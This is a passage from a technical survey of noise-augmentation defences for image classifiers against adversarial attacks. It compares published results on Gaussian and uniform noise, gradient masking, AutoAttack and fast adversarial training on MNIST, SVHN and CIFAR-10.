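(Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with 90%. Virtual adversarial training uses perturbations that change the network's output as much as possible, whatever the label.)

Adding Gaussian copies to the training data more than doubled the average perturbation, from 0.202 to 0.440. But an attack that increases the perturbation until the prediction changes should leave almost no accuracy, and even the undefended network kept 52%. The attack evidently stopped before changing the prediction on many images, so the perturbation sizes don't reliably measure the distance to the decision boundary.

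The drop in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that the network's scores change slowly around an image, or only that the network is very confident. Label smoothing discourages high confidence, and it had the highest sensitivity in the table.

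Zantedeschi and colleagues also made adversarial examples on an undefended residual network and tried them on the other networks. The figures are accuracies:

| Transferred attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Gaussian copies | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, Gaussian copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 94.46% | 98.47% | 51.55% | 59.96% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 40.70% | 80.25% | 57.22% | 71.93% |
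| DeepFool | 92.95% | 97.84% | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| JSMA | 97.95% | 98.96% | 76.85% | 76.45% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.10% | 97.87% | 77.79% | 76.61% |

The last three attacks search for small perturbations that only just fool the source network. On MNIST, noise helped against all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, it helped against the two FGSM attacks, but accuracy under the other three was about one percentage point lower than with no defence.

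### The claim about confidence

According to Zantedeschi and colleagues, a gradual fall in confidence away from the data is "peculiar to using a Gaussian distribution". They compared Gaussian with uniform noise only on their two toy datasets, circles and half-moons. They gave σ = 0.3 for the Gaussian noise but no width for the uniform noise, so the more gradual fall with Gaussian noise could reflect a difference in noise size. They did not test the toy networks against adversarial attacks, and their image experiments did not include uniform noise.

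The claim does have some logic in two dimensions. Every copy keeps its original label, so the loss rewards full confidence at every copy, however far it has moved. Confidence should fall only where copies with different labels overlap. Take a dataset of just two points with opposite labels, a distance D apart. With unlimited Gaussian copies, the classifier with the lowest expected loss gives the following log-odds at a distance t from the midpoint, measured towards the first point:

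$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{D\,t}{\sigma^2}$$

With Gaussian noise, the best classifier's confidence changes smoothly from one point to the other. With uniform noise, it is fully confident where only one point's copies can land and 50% confident where both points' copies can, with a sudden jump between these regions.

For images, the Gaussian version is almost as abrupt. If D = 1 and σ = 0.3, the change from 99% confidence in one class to 99% in the other takes 83% of the distance between the points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit at less than 9. With D = 9 and the same σ, the change takes only 1% of the distance. A real network has many more training points and won't match this ideal exactly, but the toy plots give little reason to expect confidence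 to change gradually on images.

### A stronger attack on Gaussian augmentation

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (November 2017), Carlini and Wagner tested the defence of Zantedeschi and colleagues. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, using the same values of σ. They describe drawing new noise for each training instance, so they may not have used ten stored copies.

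Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class t. It minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big)$$

where Z denotes the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, and a binary search sets the constant c. The raw scores can still have a useful gradient when the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that theirs has vanished.

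Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images, each with a random wrong class as its target. The attack succeeded every time. The table gives the mean L2 length of the changes:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and bounded ReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise alone increased the mean distance by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. Zantedeschi and colleagues had found an increase of 118% with FGSM. The two tests differ in several ways, including how they measure distance, but most of the earlier gain probably arose because FGSM is a weak attack.

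The smaller gain is probably real, since the same strong attack needed larger perturbations on both datasets, but it is still not much of a defence. Carlini and Wagner judged that, contrary to the original claim, the adversarial examples were no easier to see than those for an undefended network, and that adversarial training increases the distance by much more.

### Ten uniform copies per image

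Chernyak and colleagues reported much larger gains with uniform noise. They trained five networks per setting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), using both the original images and the noisy copies. The noise was U(−0.3, 0.3) on MNIST and U(−16/255, 16/255) on CIFAR-10. The attacks had L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

The table shows accuracy under white-box attack for different numbers of stored copies, with the standard deviation across the five networks:

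| Dataset | Copies per image | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.43% | 69.83 ± 2.62% | 50.59 ± 1.93% |
| MNIST | 5 | 99.46% | 97.55 ± 0.27% | 96.24 ± 0.39% |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.49% | 98.89 ± 0.05% | 99.49 ± 0.02% |
| SVHN | 1 | 93.24% | 32.47 ± 2.06% | 20.89 ± 2.09% |
| SVHN | 5 | 93.47% | 62.23 ± 0.24% | 57.10 ± 0.36% |
| SVHN | 10 | 93.64% | 70.53 ± 1.32% | 67.80 ± 1.45% |
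| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.00% | 50.69 ± 3.13% | 7.77 ± 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 90.01% | 57.84 ± 6.50% | 21.77 ± 4.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.56% | 64.09 ± 2.66% | 40.76 ± 11.16% |

Measured robustness increased with the number of copies on every dataset. On SVHN, 20 copies raised accuracy under PGD to 80.32%, and accuracy had not levelled off. Even on CIFAR-10, the gain of 33 points between one and ten copies is too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

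However, the number of training updates may also have changed. With the originals included, one copy per image gives 100,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten copies give 550,000. If the number of passes stayed the same, the ten-copy networks received 5.5 times as many updates as the one-copy networks.

On SVHN, Chernyak and colleagues tried noise half-widths of 8/255, 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255 with ten copies. The narrowest gave the best clean and robust accuracy, and the widest made both worse.

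On MNIST they also trained networks on ten Gaussian copies from N(0, 0.3²), and uniform noise did better:

| Attack on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Uniform copies | Gaussian copies |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 98.89 ± 0.05% | 89.99 ± 1.35% |
| White-box PGD, 100 steps | 99.49 ± 0.02% | 95.91 ± 1.27% |
| Transferred FGSM | 98.85 ± 0.02% | 97.32 ± 0.49% |
| Transferred PGD, 100 steps | 98.40 ± 0.03% | 98.05 ± 0.82% |

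The Gaussian noise was √3 times as large as the uniform noise, so these results cannot separate the effect of the noise's shape from the effect of its size. For the transferred attacks, Chernyak and colleagues made adversarial examples on the other four networks trained in the same way. Under transferred PGD, uniform noise's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 0.35, which is within the variation between Gaussian runs.

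Bounded noise of this size could work well on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1. Noise from U(−0.3, 0.3) leaves a black pixel at 0.3 or below and a white one at 0.7 or above, so a network could remove all the noise on these pixels by applying a threshold at 0.5. The same threshold would remove an attack with ε = 0.3. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes 4.8% of black or white pixels across the threshold. With σ = 0.173, which matches the variance of the uniform noise, that share falls to 0.2%, so most of the difference comes from the larger variance. Nothing similar works for CIFAR-10, because its pixels take values across the whole range.

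### Stored copies against fresh noise

Chernyak and colleagues also compared their method with fresh noise on CIFAR-10. The fresh Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of σ = 16/255, again √3 times that of the uniform noise.

| Training noise | Clean images included | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 95.79% | 46.38% | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| Fresh uniform | no | 95.17% | 51.61% | 8.19% | 4.23% |
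| Fresh Gaussian | no | 96.11% | 58.41% | 2.78% | 0.57% |
| Fresh uniform | yes | 95.70% | 62.53% | 19.71% | 4.23% |
| Fresh Gaussian | yes | 95.00% | 62.00% | 25.54% | 20.30% |
| Stored uniform, ten copies | yes | 91.56% | 64.09% | 46.41% | 40.76% |

The published table appears to contain an error. The two fresh-uniform rows have identical results at 40 and 100 steps of PGD, although they differ by more than 11 points at 20 steps. The mistake is probably in the row with clean images, where the drop from 19.71% at 20 steps to 5.68% at 40 looks too steep.

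The repeated entries do not affect the results at 20 steps. There, uniform noise scored 5.4 points higher than Gaussian noise without clean images and 5.8 points lower with them. The fresh-noise results have no standard deviations and seem to come from single networks. Among the five stored-copy networks, the standard deviation at 20 steps was 8 points. A reversal of this size could easily be due to chance, so the table gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

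Networks trained on stored noisy copies resisted PGD attacks better than those trained with any kind of fresh noise. Chernyak and colleagues suggest that fresh noise makes the total loss vary too much during training, because the network almost never sees the same input twice. But if noise works by covering the directions around each image, fresh noise should do at least as well, since it covers more of them.

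A single stored copy allows a fairer comparison, because training on clean images plus one stored copy uses as many rows per pass as training on clean images plus one fresh copy. The stored-copy networks averaged 16.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the fresh-noise network scored 19.71%, so storing the noise brought no advantage at equal rows per pass. The fresh-noise network also had higher clean accuracy, 95.70% against 90.00%, a gap large enough to suggest that other training settings differed too. Stored noise had an advantage only with more copies, which means more rows and probably more updates.

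### Signs of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training remained effective, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

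Many of those defences interfered with gradients by design, for example by adding a step with no usable derivative or by randomly changing the input before classifying it. Networks trained on stored noisy copies are ordinary networks at test time, so any gradient masking must come from what they learned.

Very high confidence is one way that this can happen. For a network with scores z and probabilities p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

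$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the probability of the correct class y is close to 1, every term in the gradient is close to zero, and a computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so they leave the image unchanged.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD was ineffective against it. When they divided all the network's scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, PGD found far more errors.

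A network that sees the same ten copies of an image in every pass could become extremely confident about them. That confidence would also explain why stored copies seem to resist PGD better than fresh noise. Repeating the attacks with rescaled scores would be an easy way to test this hypothesis.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Two are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones and that black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, beat white-box ones. The others are that random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks don't, that unlimited attacks fall short of 100% success, and that larger values of ε do not raise the success rate. Carlini and colleagues add a check on convergence: doubling the number of attack steps should not find more errors. The results of Chernyak and colleagues for ten stored copies allow three of these checks:

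| Warning sign | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | Yes: 98.89% against 99.49% | No: 70.53% against 67.80% | No: 64.09% against 40.76% |
| Transferred PGD beats white-box PGD | Yes: 98.40% against 99.49% | No: 73.82% against 67.80% | No: 73.94% against 40.76% |
| Accuracy still falls with more steps | No figures | No: 67.80% at 20 and at 100 steps | Yes: 46.42% at 20, 43.25% at 40, 40.76% at 100 |

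White-box PGD failed most clearly on MNIST with ten copies. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 99.49%, the same as with no attack. One FGSM step roughly doubled the number of errors, and transferred PGD roughly tripled it, so white-box PGD missed errors within its perturbation limit. Its small step size may be part of the reason. Each step was 1/255, so PGD needed 77 of its 100 steps to move a pixel as far as FGSM does in one. With one or five copies, however, PGD still found more errors than FGSM.

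The MNIST figure is also implausibly high. Croce and Hein re-tested nine published MNIST defences at the same limit, and the best had 93.96% robust accuracy, with a proven lower bound of 93.32%.

On CIFAR-10, white-box PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM and the transferred attacks did, as it should, but it had not converged, so the true robust accuracy must be below 40.76%. These results do not show how far below. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop from one-step to stronger attacks as another sign of masking. The drop here was 23 points, but it is weaker evidence of masking because the ordinary network in the same trial fell by 46 points and had almost no robustness to mask.

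The variation between networks is more suspicious. Chernyak and colleagues attribute the higher standard deviation with more copies to the extra randomness in the training data. But an average over ten draws varies less than a single draw, so more copies should make the networks more alike. The same five CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 11 points under white-box PGD but less than 1 point under transferred PGD. If their decision boundaries lay at very different distances from the data, results under transferred attacks should probably vary more too. Gradients that happen to be more useful to an attacker in some networks than in others would explain both results.

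SVHN shows none of the three signs, but masking is still possible. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five signs do not catch every case. Stable accuracy between 20 and 100 steps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stalls early, at a lower loss than a better attack can reach.

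### Evidence for a real gain

Gradient masking cannot protect a network against transferred attacks, because the attacker computes the gradients on another network. The stored-copy networks did well against these attacks. On CIFAR-10, they had 88.20% accuracy on PGD examples made on an ordinary network and 73.94% on examples made on an adversarially trained one. On SVHN, they had 73.82% accuracy on examples made on other stored-copy networks.

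Chernyak and colleagues do not show, alongside these results, how well an undefended network withstands the same examples. The figures are harder to interpret without that control, because transferred examples often fail against undefended networks too. Zantedeschi and colleagues included the control, and in their trial noise gave no benefit on CIFAR-10 against three of the five transferred attacks.

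*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high white-box accuracy and fair black-box accuracy together point to a mixture of masking and real improvement. This seems the most likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN results. It also fits Carlini and Wagner's 2017 re-test, in which most of the apparent gain disappeared but some remained.

Chernyak and colleagues also added ten random perturbations to each CIFAR-10 test image and measured how much the loss changed. The average change was 0.036 for their network and 0.6 for an ordinary one. They concluded that the loss around test images had become flatter, but the perturbations came from the same distribution as the training noise.

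Noise tests can help evaluate defences that don't train on noise. Ford and colleagues found that several defences with masked gradients classified images with Gaussian noise no better than ordinary networks did, so a lack of improvement on this test is a warning sign. A network trained on noise passes the test because of that training, whether or not its gradients are useful. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against training on the kinds of noise used to test for general robustness.

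### AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with different kinds of attack, including at least one that uses no gradients, and consider FGSM alone an inadequate test. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. The best test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for the specific defence.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

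1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress slows and then restarts from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

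The second loss deals with overconfidence. In its untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by scaling up its confidence.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that use no randomness at test time. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with Auto-PGD's other loss. Chernyak and colleagues relied on FGSM and PGD, so their tests could have missed a failure of this kind.

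The defences that Chernyak and colleagues used for comparison also scored lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, ME-Net, which preprocesses images at random, fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Chernyak and colleagues claimed more robustness than standard adversarial training, but their CIFAR-10 average of 40.76% under ordinary PGD is lower than the 44.04% that the adversarially trained network scored under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

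A defence can score well under AutoAttack without being robust, although *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Boytsov (2025) built randomised groups of networks that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, traced the effect to gradient masking in networks with a fully differentiable block of layers added at the front, so masking does not require a non-differentiable step. A good AutoAttack score for a stored-copy network would therefore be strong evidence of robustness but not proof.

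No such score seems to exist. Croce and Hein published their tests the year before Chernyak and colleagues' paper, and the only direct re-test of Gaussian copies, by Carlini and Wagner, may have used fresh noise. Papers on new defences still use Gaussian augmentation as a baseline, for instance *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026). For the uniform-noise networks, the most useful missing tests are an attack on the raw scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Square Attack for MNIST. In all nine networks that Croce and Hein tried, Square Attack found more errors than the defences' own papers had reported.

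## Trials with fresh noise in every pass

A network trained on fresh noise in every pass has no fixed set of noisy copies to memorise. On CIFAR-10, this training has improved robustness slightly or not at all, and large noise has greatly reduced accuracy. Adversarial training has improved the same network's robustness much more. Noise has helped more when researchers fitted it to the network's errors or added it before an attack step.

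### Cube and ball noise at the same length

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds and cats, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images per pair. For each pair they trained one network without noise, three with cube noise and three with Euclidean ball noise, and kept all other settings the same. They measured attack lengths with the one-direction search from their noise tests, up to an L2 distance of 5.

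The table gives test-image results averaged over the nine pairs. Susceptibility is the share of correctly classified images that the attack could flip. The last column gives the share of all test images that the network classified correctly and the attack never flipped.

| Training noise | Typical noise length | Accuracy | Susceptibility | Mean length of successful attacks | Correct and never flipped |
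|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 | 9.4% |
| Cube, a = 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 | 5.4% |
| Ball, b = 3.2 | 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 | 4.2% |
| Cube, a = 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 | 6.0% |
| Ball, b = 16 | 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 | 6.1% |
| Cube, a = 1.0 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 | 7.8% |
| Ball, b = 32 | 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 | 7.6% |

The smallest noise made the networks easier to attack, cutting the mean attack length by almost half and raising susceptibility by about five points. With the largest noise, susceptibility was about the same as with no noise, but accuracy was nine points lower. Sutton and colleagues conclude that even large noise during training does not significantly reduce susceptibility, and that it causes a large drop in accuracy.

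The mean attack length increased with the size of the noise, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this could be a side effect of lower accuracy. The mean covers only correctly classified images, and a less accurate network tends to misclassify the images nearest the boundary, which removes the shortest attacks. This could explain the whole rise from 0.91 without noise to 1.01 with the widest cube. The number of attackable images fell by 9%, and removing 9% of images with attack lengths near zero would raise the mean to 1.00. Lower accuracy cannot explain the rise from 0.51 with the narrowest cube to 1.01 with the widest, since the same calculation gives only 0.58. Large noise therefore seems to have left the boundary farther away than small noise did, but not clearly farther than no noise.

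The pairs behind these averages differed widely. With the widest cube, the mean attack length rose from 0.37 to 1.05 for birds and cats but fell from 1.35 to 0.64 for cars and birds. Each setting had only one network, so chance could account for much of the variation between pairs.

Noise from the widest cube also lowered accuracy on clean training images, from 99.6% to 87.0%. The networks had difficulty learning the task itself, which is unsurprising because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 and pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

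The shape of the noise made very little difference. At the same length, cube and ball noise differed by at most 0.7 points in average accuracy and 1.3 points in average susceptibility. The largest gap for a single pair was ten points, for horses and ships with the smallest noise. It shrank to one or two points with larger noise, so it was probably due to chance.

Ball noise is a close substitute for Gaussian noise, which the trial did not include, for images of this size. The three balls correspond to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.058, 0.29 and 0.58. This supports the earlier prediction that cube and Gaussian noise of equal variance have nearly the same effect on images.

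The attack is the weakest part of the trial, because it gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The limit of 5 is also ten times the 0.5 commonly used in L2 tests on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network should fail on almost every image at a distance of 5, so the 9.4% of images on which it seemed robust probably reflect failures of the attack. A change of a few percentage points in susceptibility is therefore weak evidence about robustness to small attacks.

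Overconfidence is an unlikely cause of these failures, because each network has a single output score and the attack rescales the gradient to length 1.

Sutton and colleagues suggest that noise might work better if the trainer first reduced the number of dimensions in the data. This fits the theory, but they did not test it.

### Gaussian noise and adversarial training on the same network

*Self-Progressing Robust Training* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared fresh Gaussian noise with adversarial training on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. It used VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and noise with σ = 0.1. The attack was PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, or about 8/255.

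Their main aim was to test a new method with three ingredients: Gaussian noise, Mixup and learned label smoothing. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Learned label smoothing takes some of the target probability away from the correct class and adjusts how it is spread over the classes as training proceeds. They tested the ingredients separately and together, which gives a result for noise alone:

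| Training | Accuracy after PGD, 20 steps | Accuracy after PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.60% | 0.10% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Adversarial training | 36.63% | 36.29% |
| Mixup | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Learned label smoothing | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Gaussian noise and Mixup | 41.88% | 40.29% |
| Gaussian noise and learned label smoothing | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| All three | 62.64% | 58.93% |

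Training with noise alone gave 9.46% robust accuracy, about a quarter of what adversarial training gave. This is within the range of 0.6% to 20.3% that Chernyak and colleagues reported for fresh noise at 100 steps. The noise vectors were typically 5.5 units long, more than three times the 1.7 maximum that the attack's limit allows, yet the network still misclassified about nine in ten images under PGD.

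The combined methods look much better, but they need a stronger test. The full method beat adversarial training by more than 20 points under PGD, the kind of attack adversarial training prepares a network for. Accuracy with learned label smoothing alone fell by 20 points when PGD took 100 steps instead of 20, and the full method lost another point at 200 steps. Label smoothing also changes the network's confidence, so AutoAttack would be a better check than PGD.

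Cheng and colleagues also tested with PGD examples made on ordinary networks. The full method kept 86.28% accuracy on these, close to its clean accuracy of 89.15%, and adversarial training kept 79.13%, close to its clean accuracy of 80.32%. The transferred examples were therefore too weak to test either defence well.

The advantage of random noise is that it adds almost no training time. On Cheng and colleagues' hardware, ten passes of ordinary training took 147 seconds, while ten passes of adversarial training took 1,327 seconds. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy from 93.34% to 80.32%.

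Adversarial training has improved considerably since then. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that a much larger network kept about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. No published result for noise augmentation alone comes close under a comparable test.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training on average loss leaves classifiers too vulnerable to small perturbations, while training on the worst case is too cautious. They propose a compromise that ignores a small share ρ of the perturbations around each image. An image then counts as a failure only if the classifier h gets more than that share wrong:

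$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\Pr_{\delta\sim q}\big(h(x+\delta)\neq y\big)>\rho\big]\Big]$$

With ρ close to 0, this is nearly the goal of adversarial training. For networks, the method replaces the count of failures with a loss that training can reduce gradually. When CIFAR-10 networks were required to withstand 99% of the points in an L-infinity ball, the method beat every baseline by at least six percentage points.

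Passing this 99% test is a much weaker property than adversarial robustness, because a network can pass with a tiny margin. Suppose the noise is uniform on a cube of half-width 8/255, and the boundary is flat with a random direction. If the network gets 1% of draws wrong, the boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.042 from the input. An attack that moves every pixel value in the worst direction can reach it by changing each by about a quarter of one colour step, or 3% of the cube's half-width.

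### A task with a known correct answer

Noise augmentation assumes that adding noise doesn't change the correct answer, which is not always true. Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, studied this with an artificial task in which a network predicts the positions of a cube's corners from a 41 × 41 pixel picture. A program drew the pictures, so Avrutskiy could calculate how the correct answer should change under any small perturbation.

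A network can fail on this task by being too sensitive, so that its answer changes when the correct one does not, or too rigid, so that its answer stays the same when the cube in the picture moves. Avrutskiy measured how quickly the error grows in the worst direction for each kind of failure and for both together.

The networks trained for 2,000 passes with fresh Gaussian noise in each, so each picture appeared with more noise vectors than it has pixels. For a network with 4 million weights, Avrutskiy tried values of σ from 0.005 to 0.17. More noise steadily reduced sensitivity, but from about σ = 0.1 rigidity became the bigger problem and overall vulnerability rose again. Vulnerability was lowest at σ = 0.095. The test error on clean pictures rose well before that, from 0.43% without noise to 2.47% at σ = 0.055.

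Larger networks fitted the noise around their training pictures but were less stable around other pictures. At σ = 0.055, the network with 4 million weights had similar sensitivity scores on training and test pictures, 16.5% and 17.0%. A network with 20 million weights, trained for slightly longer, scored 8.2% on training pictures but 15.7% on test pictures. Avrutskiy suggests that it had formed regions of constant output around the training pictures. The gap between its scores resembles the one that Ford and colleagues found between noisy training and test images.

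These results may not hold for classification. The network predicts positions, so even a slight movement of the cube changes the correct answer, whereas most small changes to a photograph of a cat leave the correct label the same. The analysis also covers only very small perturbations, and Avrutskiy did not compare noise with adversarial training.

### The best noise distribution

Uniform and Gaussian noise have shapes that the trainer chooses in advance. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, worked out what distribution would make training on random perturbations equivalent to adversarial training. They replaced the search for the worst perturbation with a search for the worst distribution λ of perturbations:

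$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\Big]$$

In noise augmentation, λ is fixed and usually the same for every image, which Robey and colleagues class as a suboptimal choice. Their formula for the best distribution is

$$\lambda^{\star}(\delta\mid x,y)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\max\big(0,\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\mu\big)$$

Here μ is a threshold on the loss. Perturbations with a loss below μ have zero probability, and above μ the probability density is proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds μ. The constant γ makes the total probability equal 1. Each image has its own μ and γ, and the distribution changes as the network learns.

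If the loss has a single highest point, no spread-out distribution can reach the maximum exactly. The formula then gives the best distribution for a given amount of spread. As γ shrinks, μ approaches the highest loss and the distribution concentrates around the worst perturbation.

By this formula, the best distribution favours perturbations that point towards the decision boundary, because the loss usually rises in that direction and falls in the opposite one. The best distribution is therefore generally neither Gaussian nor isotropic. Gaussian and ball noise are both isotropic, meaning they treat all directions alike. Cube noise isn't exactly isotropic, because a cube has corners, but the directions of the corners don't depend on where the boundary is.

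In high dimensions, noise needs more than a slight preference for the right direction. Robey and colleagues describe a simpler distribution, with density proportional to the loss itself, as "over-smoothed". If the loss is linear across a cube in 3,072 dimensions and its gradient is spread over all the coordinates, draws from this distribution raise the average loss by less than one five-thousandth as much as the worst perturbation does, so for practical purposes they are still uniform noise.

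They used Langevin Monte Carlo to sample from a more useful distribution. This method moves a perturbation in the direction that raises the loss and adds a little randomness at each step. PGD is a special case of their procedure. A ResNet-18 network trained this way kept more than 50% adversarial accuracy and more than 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for fitting perturbations to the network, but doing so loses the main advantage of random noise, because the trainer must again compute gradients with respect to the input at every step.

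### Noise inside the network

A cheaper approach is to measure the useful directions once and then draw noise from them. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* describes a test of this idea from June 2026, mainly on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The procedure was:

1. Train a small convolutional network in the usual way.
2. Attack the training images and record how the attacks change the activations, or outputs, of the second convolutional layer.
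3. Calculate the covariance of these changes, which shows how much each unit changes and which units change together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer, keep the layers up to it fixed, and retrain the later layers on clean images for ten passes.

The controls used noise with the same average variance but less structure. One had a different variance for each unit but no correlations, and the other had equal variance in every unit. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.1, apparently in the L-infinity norm, accuracy was 54% with the full structure, 37% without correlations and 26% with equal variance. (The paper's text also gives 55% at ε = 0.166, but its table has 33% at 0.16, so the text probably quotes the result for a weaker attack.)

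The experimenters also calculated the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise instead of attacked images. Accuracy was then 69% at ε = 0.04, compared with 72% for the covariance from AutoPGD attacks, and 33% compared with 25% at ε = 0.18. The first layers of the network seem to stretch random pixel noise in some of the same directions that attacks exploit. But the benefit of structure depended on the layer. In the first convolutional layer, uncorrelated noise gave 56% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 49% for fully structured noise.

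Gaussian pixel noise with σ = 0.45 generally protected better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. Combining structured noise with pixel noise of σ = 0.25 beat either method alone, particularly against strong attacks. Standard adversarial training was better than structured noise, reaching 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57%.

The result for pixel noise doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the experimenters also added noise to the images during testing. This noise changes the gradient from one attack step to the next, which can make PGD less effective. An attack that averages the gradient over many noise draws would be a fairer test.

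### Uniform noise before a one-step attack

Noise has a clearer benefit as part of fast adversarial training. Training with FGSM takes much less compute than training with PGD because it uses only one attack step, but it can fail suddenly. In this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, the network continues to resist FGSM while its accuracy under PGD collapses, often to zero.

An earlier remedy, RS-FGSM, adds a random perturbation before the FGSM step and then clips the result so that no pixel moves by more than ε. It works for small ε but can still collapse at larger values. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed a version with stronger noise and no clipping, called N-FGSM:

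1. Add noise drawn uniformly from [-k, k] to every pixel value, usually with k = 2ε.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the noisy image.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Train on the result with the original label, even if it is more than ε away from the original image.

Clipping is harmful because it can undo much of the attack step. If the noise has already moved a pixel value to the edge of the allowed range, a further step in the same direction has no effect after clipping. The final perturbation is then closer to plain noise.

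Experiments on CIFAR-10 show that larger attack steps in training need stronger noise. Each network was tested against PGD with 50 steps, ten random restarts and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. A network trained with noise of half-width ε and an attack step of 1.25ε kept 49.68% accuracy. Increasing the step to 1.5ε without changing the noise reduced accuracy to zero. Training without noise also ended at zero accuracy, even with large attack steps, so larger perturbations alone did not prevent the collapse.

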